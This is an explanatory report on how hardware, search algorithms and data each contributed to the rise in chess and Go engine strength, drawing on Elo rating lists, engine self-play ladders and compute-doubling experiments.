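# How much of the progress in computer chess and Go came from hardware, algorithms and data

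## Ratings, engines and the three things being measured

Programmers have been writing chess programs since the 1950s and Go programs since the 1960s. For most of that time, tournaments, matches against people and long-running rating lists have recorded how well the programs play, and few other parts of computing have a comparable record of machine skill. Researchers have tried several ways of estimating how much of the improvement came from faster hardware, how much from better algorithms, and how much from data, such as stored openings and large collections of games to learn from. Their answers differ a lot, partly because they have measured different things under the same names.

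Computers have clearly become much better at chess and Go. By 1957 Alex Bernstein, a programmer at IBM, had a program that played complete games of chess. It took about eight minutes per move (Computer History Museum, *IBM programmer Alex Bernstein*), and novices could beat it (Computer History Museum, *First Tests*). In April 2026 the free chess engine Stockfish was rated 3652 on the main list of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026). An engine is a program that chooses moves in chess or Go. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Chess programs used about 100 million times as much computing power in 2019 as in 1957 (Thompson, Ge and Manso, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, 2022). Computers took longer to beat people at Go. In 1997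 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that it might take a hundred years, but Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol about twenty years later.

### The Elo scale

Those ratings are Elo ratings, and the scale rests on a single rule. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 70 points, 10^(−70/400) is about 0.67, so E = 1/1.67, or 0.60. The stronger player should collect 60 points from 100 games, an edge that a spectator at a handful of games could easily miss. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1 and E = 1/1.1, or 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Testers mostly run the formula backwards, from a match result to a rating gap: d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1−E)), so a 55% score implies a gap of about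 35 points.

Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives three landmarks on the human rating scale. Players call someone rated 2200 or higher a "master", the grandmaster title requires 2500, and only a few people have ever passed 2800.

The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 to everybody's rating would change no prediction, and each list has to pick its own anchor. In September 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on one CCRL list and 3829 on another, and the two lists start their games from different sets of positions (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). Games between computers also don't connect to the human rating pool, so subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from Stockfish's 3652 gives only a loose idea of how Stockfish would do against him.

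The other feature is a possible ceiling, which Regan explains. If a top engine can draw one game in five against any opponent, even a perfect one, it scores at least 0.1 per game, and by the formula no opponent can be rated more than about 380 points above it. If chess is a draw with best play, as nearly everyone believes, ratings near the top may flatten because games end in draws, even while engines keep improving.

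### How an engine picks a move

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the design that most chess engines still follow. From the position on the board, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. This branching structure is the game tree, and each position in it is a node. One move by one player is a ply, so a White move and Black's reply make two plies.

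An engine could in principle find the best move by following every line to the end of the game and working backwards, but there are far too many lines. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives around 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs give around 10^120. The engine therefore stops after some number of plies and gives each position it has reached a number, called the evaluation.

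Shannon's sample evaluation gave each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracted Black's total from White's. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more isolated pawn than Black, and five more legal moves, the position comes to 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +2. Later engines kept this form for decades and added many more terms. Current versions of Stockfish instead use a learned evaluation, in which a neural network produces the number. Either way, the number is only meaningful in a quiet position. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a whole queen ahead for one ply, so engines play out the captures before they evaluate.

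The engine then carries the numbers back up the tree. In Shannon's illustration White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine final positions to evaluate. Black picks whichever reply is worst for White. That makes A worth +1, B worth −7 and C worth −6, so White plays A. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer by evaluating fewer positions. Suppose the engine has found that A is worth +1, and the first reply it examines after B leads to −7. Black can then hold White to −7 or less after B, whatever the other two replies lead to. B cannot beat A, so the engine moves on to C, where one good reply may again be enough. If it tries the right replies first, it evaluates 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions instead of 9.

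The savings compound with depth. To refute a bad move the engine needs only one good reply, though it must then check every answer to that reply. So along the refuted lines the tree really branches only at every other ply. Write *b* for the number of moves per position and *d* for the depth. The full tree has b^d end positions, while alpha-beta at its best needs b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1 for even depths, a result of Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore that Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) discuss in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*. They take 35 moves per position for chess, which gives:

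| Depth in plies | End positions, full tree | End positions, alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 3,001,249 |

An eight-ply search with perfect pruning evaluates only about twice as many positions as a four-ply search with none. The saving depends on the engine trying a strong reply early. If it always tried the weakest replies first, it would save nothing. Engines order moves well. When Plaat and colleagues measured three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello, the first move tried produced the cut-off more than 90% of the time at nodes that the programs had searched deeply.

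Good ordering brings the growth per extra ply in chess down from 35 to about 6. Riskier shortcuts, which search unpromising lines less deeply or skip them, bring it below 2, according to Regan. This has a consequence for anyone trying to separate hardware from algorithms. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 6, a machine twice as fast buys about 0.4 of a ply. If each extra ply only doubles the work, the same machine buys a whole one. (It is a thinner ply, admittedly, since the engine has skipped more of what lies in it.)

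Search work is usually measured in nodes, or positions examined, per move or per second. MacHack, an early tournament program, examined about 10 positions a second, according to a course timeline, UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997). In a 2017 match, Stockfish examined 70 million a second, while DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), examined 80,000. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games. Its large neural network did far more computation at each position, so node counts compare engines fairly only when their evaluations take about the same computation.

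AlphaZero also used a different search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which came from Go and dates from 2006. A Go position has roughly 180 possible moves, compared with 35 in chess, and Go programs that used alpha-beta and hand-written rules played only at the level of an average amateur. Monte Carlo tree search raised them to advanced amateur strength, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021). It grows the tree unevenly, one path at a time. Each iteration starts at the current position and follows moves that have either scored well so far or had few visits. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new node and scores it by playing random moves to the end of the game or, in newer programs, by using a neural network's estimate. The program then adds the result to the running averages of every node on the path. After a fixed number of iterations, typically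 5,000 in *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), it plays the move with the most visits. The basic version needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

Engines can also look moves up. An opening book is a stored list of moves for the start of the game. An endgame table stores the exact result of every position with few enough pieces left, so an engine that reaches one of these positions doesn't need to evaluate it. Shannon considered a "dictionary" of all chess positions and dismissed it because there are around 10^43 of them. Endgame tables now cover all positions with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings.

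### Hardware, compute, algorithms and data

In this report, hardware means the machine, measured by how many operations it performs per second. Playing compute is the computation an engine uses to choose its moves during a game, which is speed multiplied by time. Two minutes a move on a slow machine is the same playing compute as one minute a move on a machine twice as fast. This equivalence is most exact for a single processor, because chess engines get less than the full benefit from extra ones. Training compute is the computation used beforehand to produce a learned evaluation, including the computation used to generate the games it learned from.

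The algorithm is the engine's procedure, including how it searches, what it prunes, what form its evaluation takes, and how its designers train that evaluation, if they do. Data is stored information that the engine uses or learns from, such as opening books, endgame tables, and collections of games and positions.

In practice, the three categories overlap. An endgame table is data, a set of files that the engine reads from disk, but programs computed those files backwards from checkmate using only the rules of chess. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that the seven-piece set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes and took exactly five months to generate on two machines, one of which had 384 threads. The complete eight-piece set would have about 90 times as many positions, and Lichess, in *Op1*, does not expect it any time soon. The partial set that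 Lichess has put online already fills 63 tebibytes. The obstacles are computing and storage, so more grandmaster games would not help.

Self-play blurs the line between data, hardware and algorithms in the same way. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips built for neural networks) to generate the games and another 64, of a newer type, to train the network on them, in a run that took nine hours. Each move in those games came from 800 iterations of tree search, so the quality of the data depended on the search algorithm as well as on the chips. DeepChess, an earlier program, was trained on a database of games between human experts. The supply of such games depends on people playing them, whereas a shortage of self-play games is mostly a shortage of training compute.

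The contributions of hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate. Programmers had known since the late 1950s that they could represent a chess position as "bitboards", strings of 64 ones and zeros with one digit for each square. Bitboards prevailed only when processors began to handle 64 bits at a time, after which an engine could update a rook's available moves along a rank in two machine cycles. That speed required both the idea and the processor.

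### What it means to credit one cause

One way to compare algorithmic and hardware progress is to measure the compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra compute that an older engine needs to match a newer one. If a new engine with one minute per move scores 50% against an old engine with eight minutes per move on the same machine, the compute-equivalent gain is 8. The programmers' work between the two versions improved play as much as three doublings in hardware speed would have.

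A real match usually gives only a bound on the gain from software. Regan cites one in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat an engine ten years older running on hardware fifty times faster. The software gain was therefore worth more than a fiftyfold hardware speedup, but the result does not show how much more.

The figure also depends on where in the range of strength the tester measures it, so the same pair of engines can have more than one correct figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old engine gains 50 Elo points from each doubling of its time. If the new engine leads by 200 points in fast games, the old one needs four doublings to catch up, and the figure is 16. If the new engine leads by 300 points in slow games because it makes better use of extra time, the old one needs six doublings, and the figure is 64.

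In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to two simultaneous changes: the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, appeared. Comparing the Swedish list with others helps separate the two effects, because the other lists added Rybka without changing their machines. Their jumps were about 120 points smaller, which is a reasonable estimate of the faster computer's contribution.

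Even a full set of measurements leaves a choice to make. Here are four invented ratings, for an old and a new engine on old and new hardware:

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2000 | 2500 |
| New engine | 2600 | 3300 |

The total rise is 1,300 points. Giving the old engine new hardware adds 500 points, or 38% of the rise. Moving the new engine to the old hardware lowers its rating by 700 points, or 54%. The new algorithms add 600 points on the old hardware and 800 on the new. The larger figures for hardware and algorithms sum to 1,500 points, 200 more than the total rise, because the new engine gains 200 points more from the new hardware than the old engine does. Both figures include those 200 points.

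We can't say how much of the progress was due to hardware without specifying what would have happened if hardware hadn't improved. If programmers had kept improving engines while chips stood still, the relevant rating is 2600, for the new engine on the old machine. If chips had improved while programmers stopped, it is 2500, for the old engine on the new machine. Both ratings only approximate these alternatives. Programmers wrote and tuned the new engine on fast computers. If they had been limited to slow ones for twenty years, they would have written a different engine, quite possibly one rated above 2600 on those machines.

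## What the rating lists and match results record

Real records seldom fill all four cells of such a table. Most either track each year's best engine on whatever machine it used, which shows total progress, or compare many engines on one machine, which shows software progress.

### Games against people

For the first few decades, chess programs got their ratings from a small number of games against people. In 1967 MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, and according to Thompson and colleagues it drew one game and lost four. This 10% score puts a player about 380 points below the average opponent. If MacHack had won one of the games it lost, it would have scored 30% and the gap would have been only about 150 points.

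Strong players saw little reason to play more games against programs. David Levy, an international master rated 2380, saw no point in a formal match against a program until 1977, because none was good enough. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. By the Elo formula that score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, but six games are far too few to establish such a lead. Winning the match does not show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating, as AI Impacts noted in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

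The earliest ratings are even less well supported. AI Impacts looked for transparent sources and found none. A chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a program rated about 800 in 1957, but AI Impacts could not trace the number. Another chart, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, several years before any program could play a complete game.

Thompson and colleagues assembled a record of computer chess ratings from 1957 to 2019. They used games between programs and people up to 2006, and after that the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports an earlier estimate by Coles of about 40 points a year since 1960. The 1957 rating is doubtful, but a 400-point error in it would change the 62-year average by only about 6 points a year.

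The join in 2006 is harder to check. By then the best programs had higher ratings than the best humans, and games between the two became rare, so there are few results for calibrating the machine scale against the human one.

### The Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) ran its rating list from 1984 to 2023. The list started with dedicated chess computers, which were boards with a built-in program, and later moved to PCs. The time limits in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) were two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for the next 20, or about three minutes a move.

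An SSDF rating applies to an engine, its opening book and its computer together. SSDF rated an engine separately on each machine it was tested on, and each engine used an opening book, in some cases one made specially for it. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives the individual match scores behind a list of 391 combinations of engine and machine. Most of the matches ran to 40 games. For example, Stockfish 10 beat Stockfish 9 by 22 to 18 on the same machine, and beat Wasp 3.5, an engine rated about 300 points lower, by 35 to 5.

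The margins of error are wide. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 15 both had 3574 and Stockfish 14 had 3557, each with an uncertainty of 30 to 45 points in either direction. On the same list, the Mephisto Roma II, a dedicated computer running at 10 MHz, had a rating of 1891. By the formula, the Mephisto would need about 16,000 games to score a single point against the leader, so nobody could measure that gap directly. SSDF estimated it through a chain of intermediate engines, each of which had mostly played opponents closer to its own strength.

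Grace found that the top SSDF rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. The average over the list's whole history is almost the same, with the top rating rising from 1631 in 1984 to 3610 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The 3610 rating belonged to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero and the first to pass 3600.

But the meaning of that growth changed along the way. Until 2000 the leading machine changed every year or two, from a 4 MHz processor in 1984 to a 450 MHz one in 2000, so the growth mixes faster computers with better programs. From 2001 the leaders stayed on one machine for years at a time. Within each of those stretches, the gain comes almost entirely from software, opening books and endgame tables:

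| Leader's machine | Years | Top rating at the start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2001–2007 | 2709 to 2935 | 38 |
| Intel Q6600, four cores at 2.4 GHz | 2008–2016 | 3238 to 3366 | 16 |
| AMD 1800X, eight cores at 3.6 GHz | 2017–2021 | 3406 to 3578 | 43 |

The figure in the middle row is low partly because of its starting point. Deep Rybka 3 led the list in 2008 with a rating of 3238, and the leader in 2013 had 3241. The choice of engines may also matter, since Grace described Houdini as the top-rated program in 2013, yet it never appears among SSDF's year-end leaders. In 2022 and 2023 the leader was Leela Chess Zero running on a graphics card, while its rivals still ran on the 1800X, so the last two years again reflect changes in both machine and program.

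### The 2008 break

The top SSDF rating rose by 303 points between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, when the new computer and Deep Rybka 3 both arrived. The new computer had twice the clock speed and four times as many cores as the old one, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points.

A rating list can easily miss a gain like that. If every program moves to the same faster machine, they all improve together, so match scores and ratings hardly change. SSDF could detect the gain because some programs stayed on the old machine, and the others could be compared with them.

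Subtracting 120 from 303 gives Rybka credit for the remaining 183 points, which is right only if Rybka gained as much from the new machine as the average program did. If Rybka made better use of the four cores, it gained more from the machine, and the software's share is smaller.

Tests of one engine on two machines give clearer evidence of hardware's effect, and SSDF ran quite a few of them. In July 2020, ten engines appeared among the top 50 entries on both the older Q6600 and the newer 1800X. Stockfish 9 was rated 3444 on the Q6600 and 3484 on the 1800X, and Komodo 11.01 was rated 3340 and 3397. The ten engines gained between 16 and 62 points on the newer machine, with an average of 39. The uncertainty in each rating is about as large as most of these differences, so the average is more reliable than any single pair. Such comparisons across several decades of hardware are much rarer.

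### One reference machine for everybody

Two other volunteer groups, CCRL and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), started rating lists in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Both have played far more games than SSDF, which had played 162,991 by May 2023. By November 2025, CEGT had played more than two million games at 40 moves in 20 minutes and 4.19 million at 40 moves in 4 minutes, and had stopped three of its other lists (Schüle 2025, *CEGT*).

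CCRL's testers own different computers, so they adjust the time limit to compensate. The main list uses 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013. According to Banks, one of the testers, they convert this limit to their own machines with a speed test based on Stockfish 10, so a tester whose computer runs the test twice as fast gives each engine half the time. Banks lists the other conditions in *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15*: engines may not think during the opponent's turn, they start from general opening books of up to 12 moves, and they have endgame tables for up to five pieces. These rules remove most of the influence of the machine and the opening book, which SSDF left in.

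CCRL therefore comes close to measuring software alone. In Grace's comparison of engines running on the same number of processors, the best engine of 2006, Rybka 1.1, was rated 256 points below the best engine on CCRL's 2013 list, a gain of roughly 37 points a year. The top rating on the main list rose from 3547 in July 2021 to 3652 in April 2026, or about 22 points a year if the scale did not shift in between. In the April comparison by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, Leela Chess Zero was second to Stockfish with a rating of 3444. But in September 2026 Stockfish 18 was practically level with an engine called Reckless on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Reckless had 4101 and Stockfish 4093, each with an uncertainty of 8 or 9 points.

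The control for hardware is imperfect. Stockfish 10 had a hand-written evaluation, while the strongest engines now use neural networks. If a newer processor speeds up neural-network arithmetic more than it speeds up Stockfish 10, the conversion gives modern engines somewhat more playing compute than they would have on the reference machine. The lists also have trouble with engines that need a graphics card, because adjusting the thinking time can't make a graphics card equivalent to an i7-4770K.

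### Scales that move

A rating list's scale can shift even when the list uses a reference machine. CCRL changed its reference machine from one Athlon model to a faster one in January 2007. *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* (Hair, 2013) still gives the faster Athlon as the reference for that list, and CCRL adopted the i7-4770K later. Grace found several jumps in CCRL's top rating shortly before 2013, and Banks told Grace that they most likely came from experiments with the rating method.

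At the start of 2012, the ratings of all the top engines on the CEGT list fell by around 200 points at once. The software available in 2011 was still available in 2012, so the drop must have come from a change in method. Comparing the top ratings from the two years would wrongly suggest that computer chess had lost about four years of progress.

SSDF's ratings changed too, though more slowly. Stockfish 9 on the 1800X was rated 3502 at the end of 2018, 3484 in July 2020 and 3474 in December 2022. The engine and computer stayed the same, but they played new opponents, and the old opponents' ratings shifted. Comparing two engines within one edition of a list, where they share a scale, is safer than comparing each year's leader with the previous year's.

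### Self-tests and draws

Developers usually measure a new version of an engine against an older version of itself, which can show a much larger gain than testing against other engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's own tests, but 379 points stronger on CCRL, which rates engines against many different opponents. The versions are about eight years apart, so the gain was about 79 points a year in the team's tests and 47 on CCRL.

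A likely reason is that successive versions of an engine have a lot in common. If two engines evaluate positions in nearly the same way, the one that looks slightly further ahead will often find the flaw in the move the other would play. Against an unrelated engine, that extra depth is only one difference among many. The CCRL figure is better for comparing eras because an engine's opponents there have different strengths and weaknesses.

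Draws distort the numbers in the opposite direction, by shrinking the measured gap between engines. In *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), 64.5% of 243,600 games between strong engines were drawn. Schröder (2026), in *Diary STC rating list*, reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish won 8,937 games, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points over its opponents. Excluding draws, it won 87% of its games, which corresponds to a lead of about 327 points.

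Both numbers are correct. The smaller one predicts the score of a match, and the larger one shows how lopsided the decisive games are. Some testers prefer to count only wins and losses, a system they call WILO. One contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* argues that WILO avoids a familiar problem with Elo, where the measured gain from an improvement shrinks as the engines get more time. Testers can also start games from positions close to winning for one side, so that fewer end in draws.

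Draws may also explain why Stockfish 13, 14 and 15 differ by 17 points or less on the SSDF list. At three minutes a move, all three versions may already have drawn most of their games against strong opponents, or the engine may have barely improved.

### Go: stones, ranks and Elo

Go has very few draws, because White normally receives compensation for moving second that includes half a point. But most of its historical record is in ranks instead of Elo ratings. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. A difference of one rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player has on the board at the start.

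The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, provides some of the earliest measurements. Each year the winning program could challenge trainee professionals in their early teens, ranked about 6 dan, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. A program that wins half its games with nine stones against a 6 dan player is about nine ranks weaker, or 4 kyu. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and later did not fall for three years. Grace estimates that it fell by slightly under one stone a year on average. The challenge recorded progress only in two-stone steps, and data on the hardware and time limits are not readily available.

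Later evidence comes from the KGS Go Server, where programs earn ranks by playing people online. These ranks are tied to human strength, unlike the ratings on today's chess lists. A version of the program Zen improved by close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. Sensei's Library, a collaborative Go wiki, recorded when programs reached a rank and held it for 20 rated games in a row, and its figures also show a gain of about a stone a year. But programmers can run their programs on any hardware, and they tend to use more powerful machines in more important tournaments. The ranks therefore measure progress from all sources combined, and they can jump when a program moves to a more powerful computer.

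Thompson and colleagues converted such results to Elo by inferring the program's rank from the opponent's rank and the handicap, then using the European Go Federation's scale to turn that rank into a rating. The scale sets neighbouring amateur ranks 100 points apart, with 1 dan at 2100. A program that plays evenly with a 6 dan player when given nine stones therefore gets about 1700, and the Ing programs' improvement from 17 stones to 13 counts as 400 points.

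The dataset of Thompson and colleagues, which starts in the 1970s and includes AlphaGo, shows an average gain of 84 points a year. A stone a year would be 100 points on the same scale, so the two estimates are fairly close, although Thompson and colleagues fitted a line through many individual programs and the Ing record follows the best program each year.

Converting Go ranks to Elo at a fixed 100 points per rank understates progress at high levels compared with low ones. Ranks are defined by handicap stones and Elo by results. Strong players make fewer large mistakes, so the stronger of two players one rank apart wins more often at dan level than among beginners. A rank near the top should therefore be worth more Elo points than a rank near the bottom.

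Human ranks cannot be converted into ratings for programs stronger than the best humans. Thompson and colleagues list AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, at 5135, and the top human player, Shin Jinseo, at 3800. The 1,335-point gap implies that Shin would score about one point in 2,200 games. AlphaGo Zero's rating must have come from games between programs, and if its opponents were closely related to it, the rating may be inflated in the same way as Stockfish's 631 points.

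## How much strength each doubling of compute buys

Programs on the rating lists usually got better hardware and better software over the same years, so the effect of compute has to be measured separately. A tester can do this by playing an engine against an identical copy that has twice as much time, or twice as many nodes, and converting the score into an Elo gap. Repeating the match with more and more compute gives the gap for each doubling.

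### The Belle experiments

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson ran the best-known early matches between versions of the same program, using Belle, a chess machine he had helped to build. The versions differed in search depth, not thinking time. In one experiment, each version from three to eight plies played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. In a larger one, each version from four to nine plies played 20 games against each of the others.

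Three-ply Belle scored 4 points out of 20 against four-ply Belle, a gap of 241 Elo points. Four-ply Belle scored 5½ against five-ply Belle, a gap of 168. These figures are rough, because one point more or less in the first match would have changed the gap to 191 or 301. Grace reports a gain of around 200 Elo points per ply for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and smaller gains above 2000, where Belle searched more than seven plies. Other accounts of the same experiments give a gain of 250.

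The Elo gain per doubling of compute is the gain per ply divided by the number of doublings a ply requires. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, a ply requires log₂ 5.5 = 2.46 doublings, so 250 points per ply works out to about 102 points per doubling, close to the old rule of 100. But David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn estimated that a ply took a sixfold increase in speed, and with 200 points per ply that gives only 77 points per doubling.

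Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, used Belle's 200 points per ply to explain why chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. Computers got exponentially faster, but the search tree grows exponentially with depth, so depth and rating both rose steadily. Levy and Newborn had similarly argued that between 1978 and 1989, each extra ply that hardware made possible went with a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Grace objects that this leaves roughly no contribution from software in those eleven years, which is hard to believe. Most of those programs were also rated above 2000, where Belle's gains per ply had already started to shrink.

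### Ladders for later engines

A 2013 ladder for the engine Houdini 3 fixed the number of nodes per move and doubled it eleven times. Every second rung is in this table:

| Nodes per move | Elo gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

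The eleven gains add up to 1,920 points, while the rule of 100 points per doubling would have given 1,100. The rule greatly underestimates the gains at the bottom of this ladder and overestimates those at the top.

A similar ladder for Stockfish 8 was also very steep at the bottom and much flatter at the top. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at about 1 million nodes per move, whereas Houdini's was still 79 at the step up to 4 million. The last doubling, from 45 to 90 seconds a game, gained only 14 points, but that result came from just 100 games. If seven in ten were draws, the margin of error was about 40 points either way. A contributor to *Stockfish 8*, a forum thread on the same version, put the gain from doubling the time at about 90 points in the conditions tested there.

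*Doubling of time control*, by a tester who posts as fastgm, is the most careful of these tests. It ran the engine Komodo 9.3 on one core and played 3,000 games per match from 1,500 openings, using each opening twice with the sides swapped. The time limit started at 10 seconds a game plus 0.1 seconds a move and doubled eight times. The successive doublings gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. The last match alone took more than 5,700 hours of engine time, which may be why few people have repeated the test.

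In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 gained 109 points from a doubling of compute when it had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and 45 points when it had 20 minutes. The 45-point figure comes from only 100 games.

These three ladders, for Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish 9, start at different places, but in each, a doubling of compute added on average 13% to 14% less strength than the one before.

Adding up the gains from successive doublings probably overstates the total gain. The rebel13.nl tests also included matches where one side had four or eight times as long. The gains from three separate doublings, starting from 15 seconds, add up to 286 points, but the copy with eight times as long led by 253. In six of the seven such comparisons, the sum is larger than the lead measured directly, though the differences are small relative to the errors.

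### Playing other engines

Self-play can also inflate the gain, as it did in the Stockfish team's tests. The programmer of the engine Diep gave another example in a discussion of Osterlund's *Elo versus speed*. A pruning rule let Diep search two plies deeper and beat the version without the rule, but the version without it did much better against other engines.

Peter Osterlund converted a chess engine from Java to C++, which doubled its speed. The gain in strength looked much larger than the 50 to 70 points that programmers then expected from a doubling, a rule he thought came from Levy and Newborn's 1991 book. So he ran a tournament of 14,976 games among Stockfish, Crafty and his own engine, Texel, each playing at 6, 12 and 24 seconds for 60 moves. Doubling the time from 6 to 12 seconds gained them 182, 146 and 178 points respectively, and doubling it again gained 144, 106 and 148.

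Averaging the pairwise results gives about 163 points per doubling against copies of the same engine and about 141 against the other two engines. Self-play therefore seems to overstate the gain, though the steps within every ladder differ from each other by more than this gap.

Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, used public rating lists to measure the gain from doubling an engine's speed. Komodo's 32-bit and 64-bit versions played identically, except that the 64-bit one ran almost exactly twice as fast, and CCRL had rated both against many opponents. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Kaufman reported that the faster version led by about 90 points at blitz speed. At a time limit ten times longer, it led by an average of 71 points over seven releases, with individual leads between 62 and 82. Because the versions differed only in speed and played varied opponents, this is better evidence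 than most self-play ladders of how much a faster computer raised an engine's rating.

### What a 1% speedup is worth

A typical improvement to Stockfish's code makes the engine a percent or two faster, far short of a doubling. According to *Useful data*, the project's page of test results, each 1% of extra speed gains 2.10 Elo points in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and 1.43 points in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. The page recommends this rule only for speedups below about 5%.

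Because speedups compound, seventy successive speedups of 1% roughly double the speed (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). The rule therefore implies about 147 points per doubling at the short limit and 100 at the long one, provided that the gain from each 1% speedup stays the same over the whole doubling.

The rule holds only roughly. On the same page, an eightfold increase in time from the 60-second limit gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling, where the rule gives 100. At the short limit, the equivalent gain is about 131 per doubling, where the rule gives 147. This shortfall is expected from the ladders, because the second and third doublings add less than the first.

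Doubling the number of cores adds less strength than doubling the time. At the 60-second limit, Stockfish gained 179 points from running eight threads (parallel copies of the search) instead of one, which is 82% of the 218 points it gained from having eight times as long. The shortfall is smaller in longer games. The Stockfish project's extrapolation suggests an efficiency of 80% or more, even with over 300 threads, at the time limits of the big engine tournaments.

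### Go

Go programs based on tree search gain about as much from compute as chess programs do. In an experiment that Grace reproduces, Baudiš and Gailly (2012, *PACHI*) raised the number of simulated games that Pachi, a strong open-source program, could run per move and measured its rating against a different Go program. Each doubling raised the rating, but by less and less. Pachi scaled less well when its work was spread over a cluster of machines without fast shared memory.

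A 2008 study ran the same kind of ladder on MoGo, one of the best Go programs of the time, and FatMan, a much weaker one. The organisers gave MoGo 64 simulated games per move and FatMan 1,024 so that they started roughly even, then doubled both numbers repeatedly. Doubling compute added about 100 points, though the gain again shrank with successive doublings. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the compute.

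Neural networks did not obviously change this. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Kai Laskos, a frequent contributor to computer chess forums, had Crazy Stone, a Go program with a learned evaluation, play itself with 10 seconds a move against 5. The side with more time won 58 of 80 games on a phone and 56 of 80 on a computer 10 to 12 times faster, gains of 168 and 147 Elo points. The first gain could easily be anything from 90 to 270, so 80 games are too few to tell whether the gain shrinks on faster hardware.

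### Why the gains shrink

fastgm also recorded Komodo's average search depth, which rose from 15.4 plies at the shortest limit to 29.9 at the longest. Each doubling added between 1.65 and 1.95 plies, with no downward trend, but the last doubling added only about a third as much strength as the first. The growth of the game tree, which people often give as the reason for diminishing returns, therefore doesn't explain why later doublings are worth less. It does explain why testers talk about doublings, since each extra ply multiplies the work and so depth rises only with the logarithm of compute.

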